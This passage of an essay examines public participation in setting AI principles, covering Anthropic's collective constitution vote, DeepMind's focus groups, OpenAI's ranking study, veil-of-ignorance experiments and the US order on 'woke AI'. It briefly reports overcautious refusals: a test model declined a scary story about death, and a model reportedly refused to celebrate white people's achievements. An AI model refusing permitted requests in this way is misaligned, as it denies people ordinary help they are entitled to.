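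The score protects clusters of opinion, which may not match the dominated groups. Suppose the third statement is a rule that the chatbot should answer with pictures whenever it can, and the 5% who oppose it are all blind. Forty-five of them are in the large cluster and five in the small one, so they have no cluster of their own and the rule passes easily. But a small cluster of wealthy people who dislike regulation would have a veto.

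Selecting for consensus also works against demands to change who has power, since these usually divide people. The researchers started the vote with 21 statements of their own, including that the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities and that it should address historical injustices. Neither of these is among the 75 principles, presumably because they scored too low, though Huang and colleagues do not explain the omission. Statements that put the common good before individual rights, or individual liberty before collective welfare, failed because the clusters disagreed about them. The principles that passed include choosing the response that is "least scary" and the one with "the most good qualities".

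The public's list was not clearly more emancipatory than the company's. Anthropic's staff had borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so their list mentioned rights to work, rest and an adequate standard of living. It also included an instruction to avoid offending people from poorer or less industrialized countries. The public's list had none of these provisions, but it included a principle, missing from Anthropic's, that answers should be accessible to people with disabilities.

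### Effects on the test model

Engineers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They asked both models questions that gave too little information to answer, to see whether the models relied on stereotypes. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, especially on disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls the difference clear but small. The models did equally well in mathematics and language understanding.

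On political questions, the public model's answers matched the opinions of every American political group two to three percentage points less closely than the other model's did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the voters' wish for impartiality. Voters may reasonably want a chatbot that does not share their views, so resemblance to public opinion is a poor test of whether it follows the public's rules.

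The experiment did not test that directly, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle in its constitution. Some principles also had effects that voters probably did not foresee. The public model refused to tell a scary story about death, while the other model wrote one. People who voted for a less scary AI were probably not thinking of horror fiction, and they had seen no examples of how a rule would change the answers.

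The instructions told participants they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Their votes determined most of the test model's principles, but Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude. According to the March 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company then added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. This was an improvement, but Anthropic alone decided which of the public's ideas to adopt.

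### Focus groups with marginalized communities

The DeepMind team began with people who have had less power. It recruited nine to twelve people from each of four groups (women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asian Americans) and paid each person $150. It held eight online discussions between December 2022 and March 2023.

Participants responded to sample conversations rather than writing rules themselves. Experts on hate speech first listed themes that mattered to each group. The researchers then used a language model to generate conversations on these themes between a hostile user and a chatbot, and chose those in which it was debatable whether the chatbot had behaved badly. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about scholarships for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot first says the user is probably eligible, then takes this back after the user mentions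 five years of work in industry. Participants objected that it had jumped to a conclusion and might discourage someone from applying.

Two researchers turned such comments into rules, for example that a chatbot should not assume anything about a user's identity or intentions that the user has not stated. Outside experts checked that the wording was faithful to the discussions. Bergman and colleagues then sorted the 38 rules by subject and compared them with the published rules for Claude, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. A rule could count under more than one subject, and the table gives each subject's share of the total in each set of rules.

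| Subject of the rule | Claude (2023) | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30% | 38% | 73% | 11% |
| Impartiality | 0% | 4% | 0% | 21% |
| Helpfulness | 5% | 17% | 7% | 19% |
| Humility about what it knows | 5% | 4% | 0% | 13% |
| Human rights | 11% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

The comparison shows less than it appears to, because the researchers had left out the most toxic conversations. Participants saw only borderline cases, none of them about weapons or threats to humanity, so they had little reason to propose rules against obvious harm. The detail in their responses is more valuable. When a chatbot explained the shortage of African Americans in technology by their lack of internet access, a participant called this only "partly correct", because states do not give Black schools the same services. A developer who wrote the rule "be accurate" would probably have accepted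 the chatbot's answer.

Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the rules, and they say it remains to be seen whether such rules reduce harm better than rules written by developers. They write that their process was not fully deliberative, because participants did not have to agree, and not fully participatory, because participants did not propose rules or control the materials. A second group of experts reviewed the rules for legal and human rights problems and found some tensions. The researchers left the experts' advice out of the published rules but concluded that deferring to experts may sometimes be a necessary corrective.

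### Rankings from nineteen countries

OpenAI started from its existing rules, the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It had previously run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In the 2025 study, each participant ranked answers to between five and twenty prompts, explained the rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer, without reading the Model Spec. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and others lived in countries such as Kenya, India, Mexico and the Netherlands. All had to be able to read English.

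A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI's remarks on pairwise preferences suggest that this figure counts pairs of answers, in which case random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also warns that the ranking model was trained on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

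OpenAI looked for possible rule changes where people and the model disagreed most, mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In one approach, a model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

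OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally against its safety policy and product plans, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update*, the two preferences it did not adopt concerned erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular audiences. There are good reasons for caution about both. A person who ranks a single persuasive message as helpful has not considered what happens when a campaign sends a million of them. But OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, who might have changed their minds on hearing this argument or had an answer to it.

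### How companies revise their rules in late 2026

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given the public a binding vote. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the company's reasons (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names two employees as lead authors, also lists several Claude models as authors, and thanks external reviewers. In late November 2026, Anthropic's online version of *Claude's Constitution* described the document as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude.

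The constitution's new form makes a vote like the one in 2023 harder to use, because participants could approve or reject a one-line rule but cannot easily amend a long argument by voting. Anthropic writes that Claude is the document's primary audience and that it chose precision over accessibility. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, replies that if the public cannot understand the text, the company should have written another version for them.

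Anthropic still asks people what they want. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, many of whom hoped for more time outside work. The survey reached far more people than the 1,002 voters of 2023, but they were all Claude users, and they were asked about their hopes for AI in general. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has asked whether outsiders who examine the constitution will get any meaningful authority to amend it.

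OpenAI keeps revising the Model Spec based on experience and feedback. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it describes collective alignment as one way to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. But in its 2025 study, the company said it would be less likely to accept changes to the rules at the top of its hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that business customers and users cannot override.

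*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, objects to the whole arrangement, in which Anthropic decides what goes into Claude's constitution. It argues that the more thorough the document becomes, the more it seems to settle questions that belong to legislatures and the public, such as whether AI should identify bombing targets. The article is right about who should decide that, but a shorter document would not return the decision to them, and it would leave critics with less to read and Anthropic with more discretion.

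### Degrees of participation

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, arranged forms of citizen participation as a ladder with eight rungs. Officials manipulate citizens or try to cure them of their complaints on the lowest two. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because citizens are heard but officials still decide. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

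Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise but not decide, which fits Arnstein's description of placation. Te Hiku's ownership of its speech models comes close to citizen control. STELA and the OpenAI study were consultations. The Anthropic experiment is harder to classify. Once the researchers had fixed the method, the votes largely determined what went into the constitution, which gave participants something close to delegated power over the test model, but it was a consultation with respect to Claude, the model people used.

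A consultation can make a company's decisions look more legitimate without limiting what it may decide. Mona Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing" in "Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" (2022). They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. The Nairobi data workers participated in building AI through their work, but nobody consulted them. In "Power to the People?" (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues also warn that companies can co-opt participation, and ask who mainly benefits from it. They distinguish participating in a system from merely being included in it, for instance through one's data.

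Three of Birhane's co-authors, William Isaac, Iason Gabriel and Shakir Mohamed, also worked on STELA, so at least some of the researchers who run consultations take this criticism seriously. Huang and colleagues write that they do not take lightly the responsibility of invoking democratic legitimacy. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the limitations of its study because people may find automated steps hard to interpret. These admissions are honest, but they do not give participants any power.

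A better defence of consultation is that it produces evidence outsiders can use. Both Anthropic's researchers and OpenAI published their participants' answers, so a journalist can now compare the companies' rules with what people asked for and demand reasons where they differ. Companies could easily go further by announcing in advance which decision a vote will settle, even a narrow one, and by explaining publicly why they reject any widely supported proposal. Freirean design would require much more of them, because communities would build their own tools on a shared platform.

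None of the three studies let people decide whether a chatbot should exist for a given purpose. Participants could shape its answers about scholarships, but not decide whether an admissions office should use it. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), twelve researchers who used chatbots in their work discussed what they could do when the answers clashed with their values. Their ideas included sliders and other controls, as well as deliberately not using the system. Academics can often choose not to use a chatbot, but applicants can't if the university uses one to assess them.

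### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

In "Against 'Democratizing AI'", the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes having more people take part in more decisions about AI. He raises five objections. Calls for participation rest on weak grounds, because much of AI does not involve the kind of power that needs democratic legitimation. Wider participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions. It takes time and money, which creates injustices of its own. Participants may overlook serious moral problems. Finally, wider participation is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt calls for it.

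The first objection is stronger for some systems than for others. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's tone can usually switch to a competitor, and a company hardly needs a popular mandate to make its product friendlier. A welfare applicant cannot switch to another city's fraud model, and an employee cannot choose the chatbot through which her employer handles complaints. By the standard of domination, the case for giving people authority over a system depends on how much they need what it controls and how easily they can leave. A vote on Smart Check would therefore be easier to justify than a vote on a chatbot's humor.

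Himmelreich is right that parliaments, courts and regulators already exist, and that a survey should not replace them. These institutions can bind a company, which no online vote has done so far. But their authority mostly ends at national borders. A Kenyan who uses an American chatbot cannot vote for the legislature that can most easily regulate its maker. OpenAI's study included people in Kenya, and although it gave them much less than a vote, it did not duplicate one they already had.

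On the third objection, the time participation takes is hardest on people who have little to spare. The Participation Council's members attended several meetings about a model they never wanted. Organizers can pay participants, as DeepMind did, and choose them by lot so that the same few volunteers don't have to attend everything. They can also reserve participation for high-stakes decisions. Participation would still be a burden, and a group that has to defend itself in many separate consultations is worse off than one protected by a good law.

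The two American studies provide some evidence that participants overlook moral problems. Neither the voters nor the focus groups produced a rule on the right to an adequate standard of living, although Anthropic's employees had copied one from a human rights declaration. Participants can easily miss a problem that nobody has shown them. The usual democratic remedy is to let people decide within limits set by rights, so that no vote can remove a minority's protection. Participants can also hear from experts before they decide, but none of the three studies offered this in any depth.

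Himmelreich rejects wider participation as a remedy for injustice and would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies that apply and enforce collective decisions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, which criticizes companies for making decisions that belong to the public, similarly favors public institutions. An emancipatory critic can accept much of this if the affected people have a strong position in those institutions. Amsterdam's welfare department was a public agency under an elected council, and it still overruled the people it investigated.

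### Who speaks for a group

Anyone who consults marginalized people must still choose which of them to consult. In *Elite Capture* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò criticizes the habit of deferring to whoever in the room belongs to an oppressed group. These people have usually got there through good schools, professional networks or an organizer's contacts, so they tend to be among the better-off members of that group. Those who defer to them may feel that they have listened to the oppressed, even though the members with the least income or freedom were absent. Táíwò adds that suffering does not by itself make anyone wise or representative.

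The DeepMind study shows how this can happen even with careful researchers. Its nine Latino participants stood for more than 60 million people. All of them spoke fluent English, had access to a video call and had been found by a recruitment firm. An undocumented farm worker who speaks only Spanish could not have taken part, though bad chatbot advice on immigration law could harm her far more than it would harm the participants. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the groups are large and varied, and they selected people of different ages, incomes and regions. This made the sample more varied, but no one had authorized the participants to speak for them.

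Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, propose starting from people's exposure to harm instead of their identity. They point out that a well-paid technology worker and a content moderator with an insecure job can live in the same country and relate to AI very differently. On this view, the moderator should have more say over how companies filter violent material, whatever her ethnicity. This is a sensible way to choose whom to invite, because exposure is easier to connect to a particular decision than membership of a broad group. But somebody still has to judge who is most exposed, and the moderators may disagree among themselves.

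Táíwò proposes less deference and more effort to build institutions through which people can get what they need. In Flint, Michigan, where the water supply contained lead, residents worked with scientists to test the water and used the results to force the authorities to act. They needed clean water more than they needed others to honour their perspective. He does not say that oppressed people's knowledge is unimportant. The residents had noticed the problem while officials were still denying it.

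For chatbots, this would mean working with organizations whose members choose their own spokespeople and can replace them. The secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association may also be better educated than the average labeller, but if he bargains away something the members care about, they can tell him so and elect someone else. A focus-group participant is paid $150 for ninety minutes, and the people she was chosen to represent never learn what she told the company.

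## Experiments on whether AI should put the worst off first

People who take part in a consultation usually know how a rule will affect them, and they may vote in their own interest. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they could not favour themselves because nobody knew their own class, race, gender, talents or beliefs. In 2023, researchers from DeepMind and the University of Oxford reported experiments in which people chose a principle for an AI assistant in a game, some of them behind such a veil. Most of those behind the veil told the assistant to help the players who had started with the least.

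### Principles that people can accept for different reasons

The proposal to use the veil for AI came three years earlier, in Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel starts from Rawls's point that reasonable people disagree about how to live, and that evidence and argument are unlikely to end the disagreement. Even if a company found the true moral theory and built it into AI, it would be imposing that theory on everyone who did not believe it. Gabriel warns that this could become a form of domination when the technology is powerful. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles that people can accept for their own reasons. For example, a Muslim and an atheist may both insist that an AI must never assist a torturer, the first because human life is sacred and the second because torture causes suffering. Rawls called such agreement an overlapping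 consensus.

Human rights are one candidate for such a consensus. Rights against violence have wide support, but they mostly rule out harmful actions and give little guidance about which goals an AI should pursue. Rights to food or health care would give more guidance but have less support. Another possibility is to combine people's views with a voting rule. Gabriel cites proofs by the economist Kenneth Arrow and others that every rule for combining individual rankings breaks at least one of a few mild conditions.

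His third candidate is the veil of ignorance. He expects that people behind it would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control and might object to a large gap between those who gain from AI and those who lose. In its strongest form, this objection would mean that an AI would not count as aligned unless it benefited the people with the least wealth and social standing in the world. A chatbot that saved office workers an hour a day but did nothing for the poorest would not qualify, even if it followed every instruction perfectly.

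Gabriel also doubts that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then give the system whatever values they like. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by maximizing a numerical reward, which resembles utilitarian reasoning. Engineers may therefore find it easier to build a system that maximizes a total than one that respects rights or ensures everyone has enough.

### Four harvests

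In a small example, four people harvest 20, 16, 12 and 4 baskets of fruit. An AI can add either 8 baskets to the first person's harvest, because her land is good, or 4 to the last person's. Which one it should help depends on whether its rule is to maximize the total harvest or to put the worst off first.

| | No AI | AI helps the first | AI helps the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvests | 20, 16, 12, 4 | 28, 16, 12, 4 | 20, 16, 12, 8 |
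| Total | 52 | 60 | 56 |
| Smallest harvest | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Sum of square roots | 13.936 | 14.756 | 14.765 |

Anyone who wants the largest total harvest helps the first person, while anyone who gives priority to whoever has the smallest harvest helps the last. Maximizing the sum of square roots is a compromise, because an extra basket counts for more when its recipient has few. It narrowly favors the last person, since going from 4 baskets to 8 adds 0.828 to the sum, while the first person's going from 20 to 28 adds 0.819.

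Rawls thought that people behind the veil would try to make the worst position as good as possible. One principle he expected them to choose is that inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*). The economist John Harsanyi argued instead that someone with an equal chance of becoming anybody would maximize her expected welfare, which makes her a utilitarian (described in Neuman 2026, *Justice After Identity*).

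In the example, someone with an equal chance of getting each plot can expect 15 baskets if the AI helps the first person and 14 if it helps the last. If she cares only about the number of baskets, she will want the AI to help the first person. If each extra basket matters less to her, as with the square roots, she may prefer that it help the last person, even without any special concern for the worst off. Not knowing which plot she will get does not by itself determine her choice, which is a good reason to study what people choose.

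### The harvesting game

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies that recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus, and members were randomly assigned dense or sparse fields. In most of the studies, participants thought the other three members were people, but they were bots.

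The researchers told each participant that she alone would choose the principle for the group's AI assistant and that the others would never know. Under one principle, "Collect as many trees as possible", the assistant worked mainly in the denser fields. Under the other, it collected trees for the players who were "most disadvantaged at the start of the round". Half the participants chose without knowing which field they had, and the rest chose after finding out (Google DeepMind, 2023).

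The table gives the odds of choosing the worst-off principle behind the veil, divided by the odds among people who knew their field. If half of the people who knew their field chose it, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did.

| Study | What was different | People analysed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version with descriptions and bar charts | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
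| 2 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Live game in which participants steered a figure | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew that the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Principles called only "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant effect |

The effect is probably closer to two or three than to nine, because the two large preregistered studies give the most precise estimates.

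After the harvest, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. They were most interested in people who would now lose the assistant's help under their first choice. In study 2, 66% of those who had chosen the worst-off principle behind the veil chose it again, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. Weidinger and colleagues see this as support for Rawls's prediction that people would still endorse their choice after learning their position.

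This evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the informed participants in sparse fields had presumably picked the worst-off principle because it benefited them, which gave them good reason to drop it when they moved to a dense field. The second round was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by being consistent. People who had chosen the largest total behind the veil were no more likely to keep that principle than informed participants who had chosen it (29% against 33%), so the veil does not make people stick to whatever principle they choose.

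### Fairness, caution and the word "disadvantaged"

A selfish but cautious person might also choose to help the worst off, in case they get a bad field themselves. Weidinger and colleagues therefore measured participants' attitudes to risk and political views, and asked them to explain their choice. One wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." In study 1, mentions of fairness or equality accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political views.

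That gap is large, but the comparison is biased towards fairness. Participants explained their choices afterwards, and someone who has just told an AI to help the disadvantaged can hardly do so without a word like "equal" or "fair". A general questionnaire on risk is much less closely related to the choice.

The result of study 4 is hard to explain by fairness. Participants behind the veil still favoured the worst-off principle, even though the others in their group were bots, which are not owed a fair share of trees. Either they acted fairly out of habit, or some of them were protecting themselves. They were not significantly more likely to stand by their choice afterwards, which suggests that the presence of other people matters more for sticking to a principle than for first choosing it.

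The wording mattered too. In Study 5, when the labels were "Principle A" and "Principle B" and only bar charts showed what each would do, the effect of the veil was no longer significant. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words before they reason morally. A simpler explanation is that the word "disadvantaged" evokes more sympathy than the phrase "as many trees as possible". The study was small, so it may have missed a modest effect. Even so, a company that held such a vote could influence the result through its choice of labels.

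In Nautilus, the researchers call the work a proof of concept. That is about right, since they recruited experienced online survey takers from one country, offered them bonuses of a pound or two, and gave them two principles to choose from.

### Adding a guaranteed minimum

The restriction to two principles is the most serious of these limits. In the best-known earlier experiment, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to agree on a principle for distributing income before any of them knew which income class they would be in. Twenty-three groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, and only one chose to maximize the lowest income.

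In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated that experiment with groups of AI agents, then ran it again with other models.

| Groups | Lowest income as high as possible | Highest average with a minimum | Another principle | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 | 23 | 3 | 7 |
| AI agents, main run | 0 | 29 | 1 | 3 |
| AI agents, Chinese models | 14 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
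| AI agents, US models | 4 | 21 | 2 | 6 |

Many participants in the harvesting game might likewise have preferred a minimum if the researchers had offered one, and Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing this. Someone would still have to make the difficult decision of how high to set the minimum. In the example of the four harvests, a guarantee of 4 baskets allows the AI to help the first person, whereas a guarantee of 6 requires it to help the last.

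Two other experiments, neither about AI, bear on the explanation. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) found that people cluster into those who prefer equality and those who prefer a larger total, and that these types are unrelated to their attitudes to risk. This supports the view that choices behind the veil reflect more than caution, but it also suggests that people disagree behind it. In a laboratory experiment by Michael Kurschilgen, summarized by the Swiss university UniDistance, participants who had to state their moral views behind a veil became less selfish, but their judgments of fairness also moved further apart. Weidinger and colleagues, by contrast, had hoped that the veil might help people with different political beliefs to agree.

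AI agents cannot make up for missing human participants. A public agency that let AI agents choose its principle could get a different answer depending on which country's models it bought. The language of the agents' instructions also mattered, with 15 of 34 groups failing to agree in Spanish, compared with four in English. Neuman is more hopeful about models as advisers. Rawls's chooser has to forget who she is, but a language model is no particular person and has learned from the writing of many different people, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere". But he adds that the texts come disproportionately from educated and well-connected people, and that a government cannot consult a community by asking a model what its members would say.

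A model will follow some rule of distribution even if nobody has chosen one. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models of that generation to divide goods among people who valued them differently. Unless the instructions mentioned fairness, the models maximized total value. Even when asked for the fairest division, they seldom proposed one that left everybody about equally satisfied, which is what people tend to favour. GPT-4o and Claude chose such a division when it was on a list of options. These models are old and their successors may behave differently, but a user who never thought about distribution would not have known that the model was applying a principle.

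### Working out whose interests a system counts

An outsider can sometimes infer such a hidden principle from a system's decisions. Economists usually give each person a weight for how much a gain to that person matters, then calculate the best decision. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) work backwards from a decision to the weights that would make it the best one.

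Suppose the AI in the orchard adds 8 baskets to the first person's harvest, when it could have added 4 to the last person's. If w₁ and w₄ are the weights of a basket for each of them, the choice makes sense only if

8 × w₁ ≥ 4 × w₄, and therefore w₄ ≤ 2 × w₁

So a basket for the last person counts at most twice as much as a basket for the first. One decision sets only a limit, but further decisions narrow the range. If on another day the AI adds 6 baskets to the last person's harvest instead of 8 to the first's, a basket for the last person must count at least a third more than one for the first. Under the square-root rule, the last person's new baskets count on average about 2.02 times as much as the first person's. The result is narrow because this is just over the limit of two.

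An auditor could do this without seeing the program, but she would have to know what each option would have achieved and what the developers believed it would achieve. If the developers wrongly thought that helping the last person would add only one basket, their honest mistake would look like indifference.

Kasy and Abebe developed the method because they were dissatisfied with the usual tests of group fairness, like those Amsterdam used. Many of these tests treat the owner's goal as given. If a hiring program predicts productivity perfectly and the employer hires whoever is most profitable, the result is fair by definition under one common test, whatever its effect on everyone else's income. They illustrate this with COMPAS, software that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. In one simulation they lowered Black defendants' scores by a point and raised white defendants' scores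 by a point, and in another they made the scores perfectly accurate. Only the accurate scores passed the fairness test, but the estimated gap in average jail time between Black and white defendants was 23 days with those scores and 12 days with the adjusted ones. These estimates assume that defendants with the same recorded features differ in no other way that affects both their scores and their time in jail, which they admit is a strong assumption.

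They also propose the implied weights as a measure of people's effective power in society. This is less convincing, because if a kind landlord took great care of his tenant's interests, an auditor who studied his decisions would conclude that the tenant was powerful. Domination depends on who could change the weights, and the weights only show whose interests count now. Kasy and Abebe come closer to addressing domination when they ask "who gets to do the treating", meaning who owns the data and who picks the goal.

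### Who allotted the plots

In the harvesting game, a random draw assigned the fields, so no player had wronged another. Outside the game, the worst-off person may harvest only 4 baskets because a better-off neighbor's grandfather took the good land, or because the village does not let women inherit. A rule that sends the AI to her plot doubles her harvest but does not return the land or change who can inherit it.

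If the harvests differ only because of the land, and the four people divided it equally, each would harvest 13 baskets without any AI. The worst-off person gets only 8 from an AI that puts her first. Whoever controls the AI could also send it elsewhere next season, and she would lose half of those 8 baskets. An emancipatory analysis would therefore start with how the land is divided and who owns the AI, and consider the choice between principles last.

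Participants in the game could not redistribute the fields or turn the assistant down, and the other players had no vote. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that later studies should test what happens if the AI belongs to one of the players. People might then defer to the owner and ask for much less.

Rawls's defenders can reply that this is a complaint about the experiment rather than the veil. He designed the veil for the main institutions of a society, including its rules of property, and he wanted equal basic liberties and fair opportunities as well as help for the least advantaged. Someone who did not know whether she would be born to the family with the good land would be unlikely to accept a rule that let it keep everything. This is a good defence of the veil, but a company that applies the veil only to the behaviour of a product it already owns leaves out the question of ownership.

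### Impartiality and taking sides

Gerdes wants researchers to side with the weaker party, and Catholic teaching speaks of a preferential option for the poor. Someone choosing behind the veil of ignorance doesn't take sides. She may still help the worst-off farmer, but for a reason the best-off farmer could also accept, since he might have been the worst off himself.

Critics doubt that anyone can be impartial in this way. Neuman recounts Iris Marion Young's argument that ideals of impartiality can suppress social differences and let a dominant group present its own standpoint as everyone's. He adds that a rich person who reasons behind a veil still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. Such experience hardly mattered in the harvesting game, because nobody had lived in the fields, but it would matter a great deal in a welfare office. An official there can sincerely imagine being a claimant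 and still not know what it is like to have an investigator arrive unannounced.

Researchers who take sides can overlook people outside the group they support. For example, a researcher who works with a warehouse union may support an agreement that moves the night shift from permanent staff to agency workers, who have no union. She would probably notice the problem if she asked what she would think of the agreement without knowing which group she belonged to. The two approaches are most useful at different stages. An inquiry can begin with the people who live under a system, as Gerdes wants, but impartial reasoning is better suited to testing the remedy they propose, because a remedy can create new victims.

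The approaches can still differ on whom to help. Suppose the person who harvests 4 baskets owns her plot and has chosen to work little, while the one who harvests 16 has a landlord who can evict him at will. Under the principle in the experiment, the AI would help her because she has the lowest income. An emancipatory approach would begin with him because he has the least power, and extra baskets would not remove the landlord's power to evict him.

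### Reasons owed to the people an AI affects

Both approaches lead to a demand for reasons. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling apply this demand to the two most common accounts of alignment, that an AI should do what people intend or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that these accounts give too little guidance when several parties have claims on a system, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects.

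A landlord might ask an assistant to draft a letter that pressures a tenant to leave. The letter would help the landlord and need not contain a lie. Whether it harms the tenant in a way that matters depends on what landlords may fairly do to tenants, which the word "harmless" does not specify. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise looks for principles that set out what each party can claim, and allows them to vary with local customs and the practice in question. For Gabriel and Keeling, an AI is aligned when it follows principles produced by a fair process. On this view, the tenant is entitled to a justification even though she has never used the assistant. This is close to Forst's right to justification, and a clear improvement on any definition of alignment that mentions only the user.

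In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel had already argued that AI in a society's basic institutions must meet a standard of public justification, and that designers must pay particular attention to its effects on the worst off. But a justification that would satisfy the tenant is different from one she has heard and can reject. The veil of ignorance is an imaginary procedure, so a company can carry it out with no tenants present.

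LaCroix objects that agreement on a fair process leaves other sources of misalignment in place, such as a badly specified objective. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* recommends spending less effort on involving people in the training of AI and more on making AI accountable to the people it makes decisions about. Its example of such accountability is the public health official, who is unelected but whose decisions people usually accept. She works under indirect democratic oversight and can give reasons that others can contest. A tenant or a welfare claimant would gain more from a right to contest a decision than from one vote among thousands on a chatbot's principles, because they can use the right when something has gone wrong and the other party has to answer them.

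### People and animals who cannot take part

Gabriel expects that everyone behind the veil would want AI to be safe, because an accident or catastrophe could hurt any of them, whatever their place in society. Safety is probably the easiest principle to agree on, but people may still disagree about how much to give up for it. If the four farmers keep the AI switched off for a season of safety tests, the first gives up baskets she can easily spare, while the last may go hungry.

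Future people and animals have interests but cannot defend them. Gabriel notes that an AI aligned with the preferences of living people would protect future people only as far as the living care about them, and the living are likely to care less about people further in the future. He would rather protect future people because they matter in themselves. He raises the same question about animals and other sentient life, and thinks one advantage of aligning AI with moral principles is that the principles can include them. The veil of ignorance can cover some of these groups, since Rawls's choosers do not know which generation they belong to. Neuman suggests that a future version of the veil might also conceal whether the chooser is human or artificial. For now he thinks human welfare should come first, because there are no strong grounds yet for giving AI systems moral standing.

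An emancipatory approach has more trouble with animals and future people than an impartial one does, because it relies on the dominated to say what is wrong and to help put it right. Animals and future people can't do this, so somebody else has to speak for them and judge what is good for them, which is the paternalism the approach otherwise tries to avoid.

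## The US order requiring ideological neutrality in government AI

While Gabriel looks for principles that people who disagree can all accept, the US government has told its agencies to buy ideologically neutral AI. President Trump signed the executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. "Woke" once meant alert to racial injustice, but conservatives now use it for progressive views on race, sex and gender that they think go too far. The order directly challenges emancipatory ethics because it treats some of the ideas behind that approach as biases that agencies should keep out of the models they buy.

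### Two principles and a definition of DEI

The order allows federal agencies to buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if its developers followed two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

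DEI, or diversity, equity and inclusion, usually refers to programmes in which employers and universities try to recruit and support people from groups they used to exclude. According to the order, DEI in AI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often each race or sex appears in a model's output, and discriminating by race or sex. It also includes "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Intersectionality is the idea that someone who belongs to two disadvantaged groups can face problems that neither group faces on average. De Zwart warned Amsterdam about this in the case of migrant women.

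An emancipatory ethicist could condemn distorted facts and racial discrimination as readily as Trump does, but could not so readily condemn the concepts. Scholars use these concepts to describe how power works and argue about how well they describe it.

The order gives three examples, without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in pictures. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

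### How the order became a contract clause

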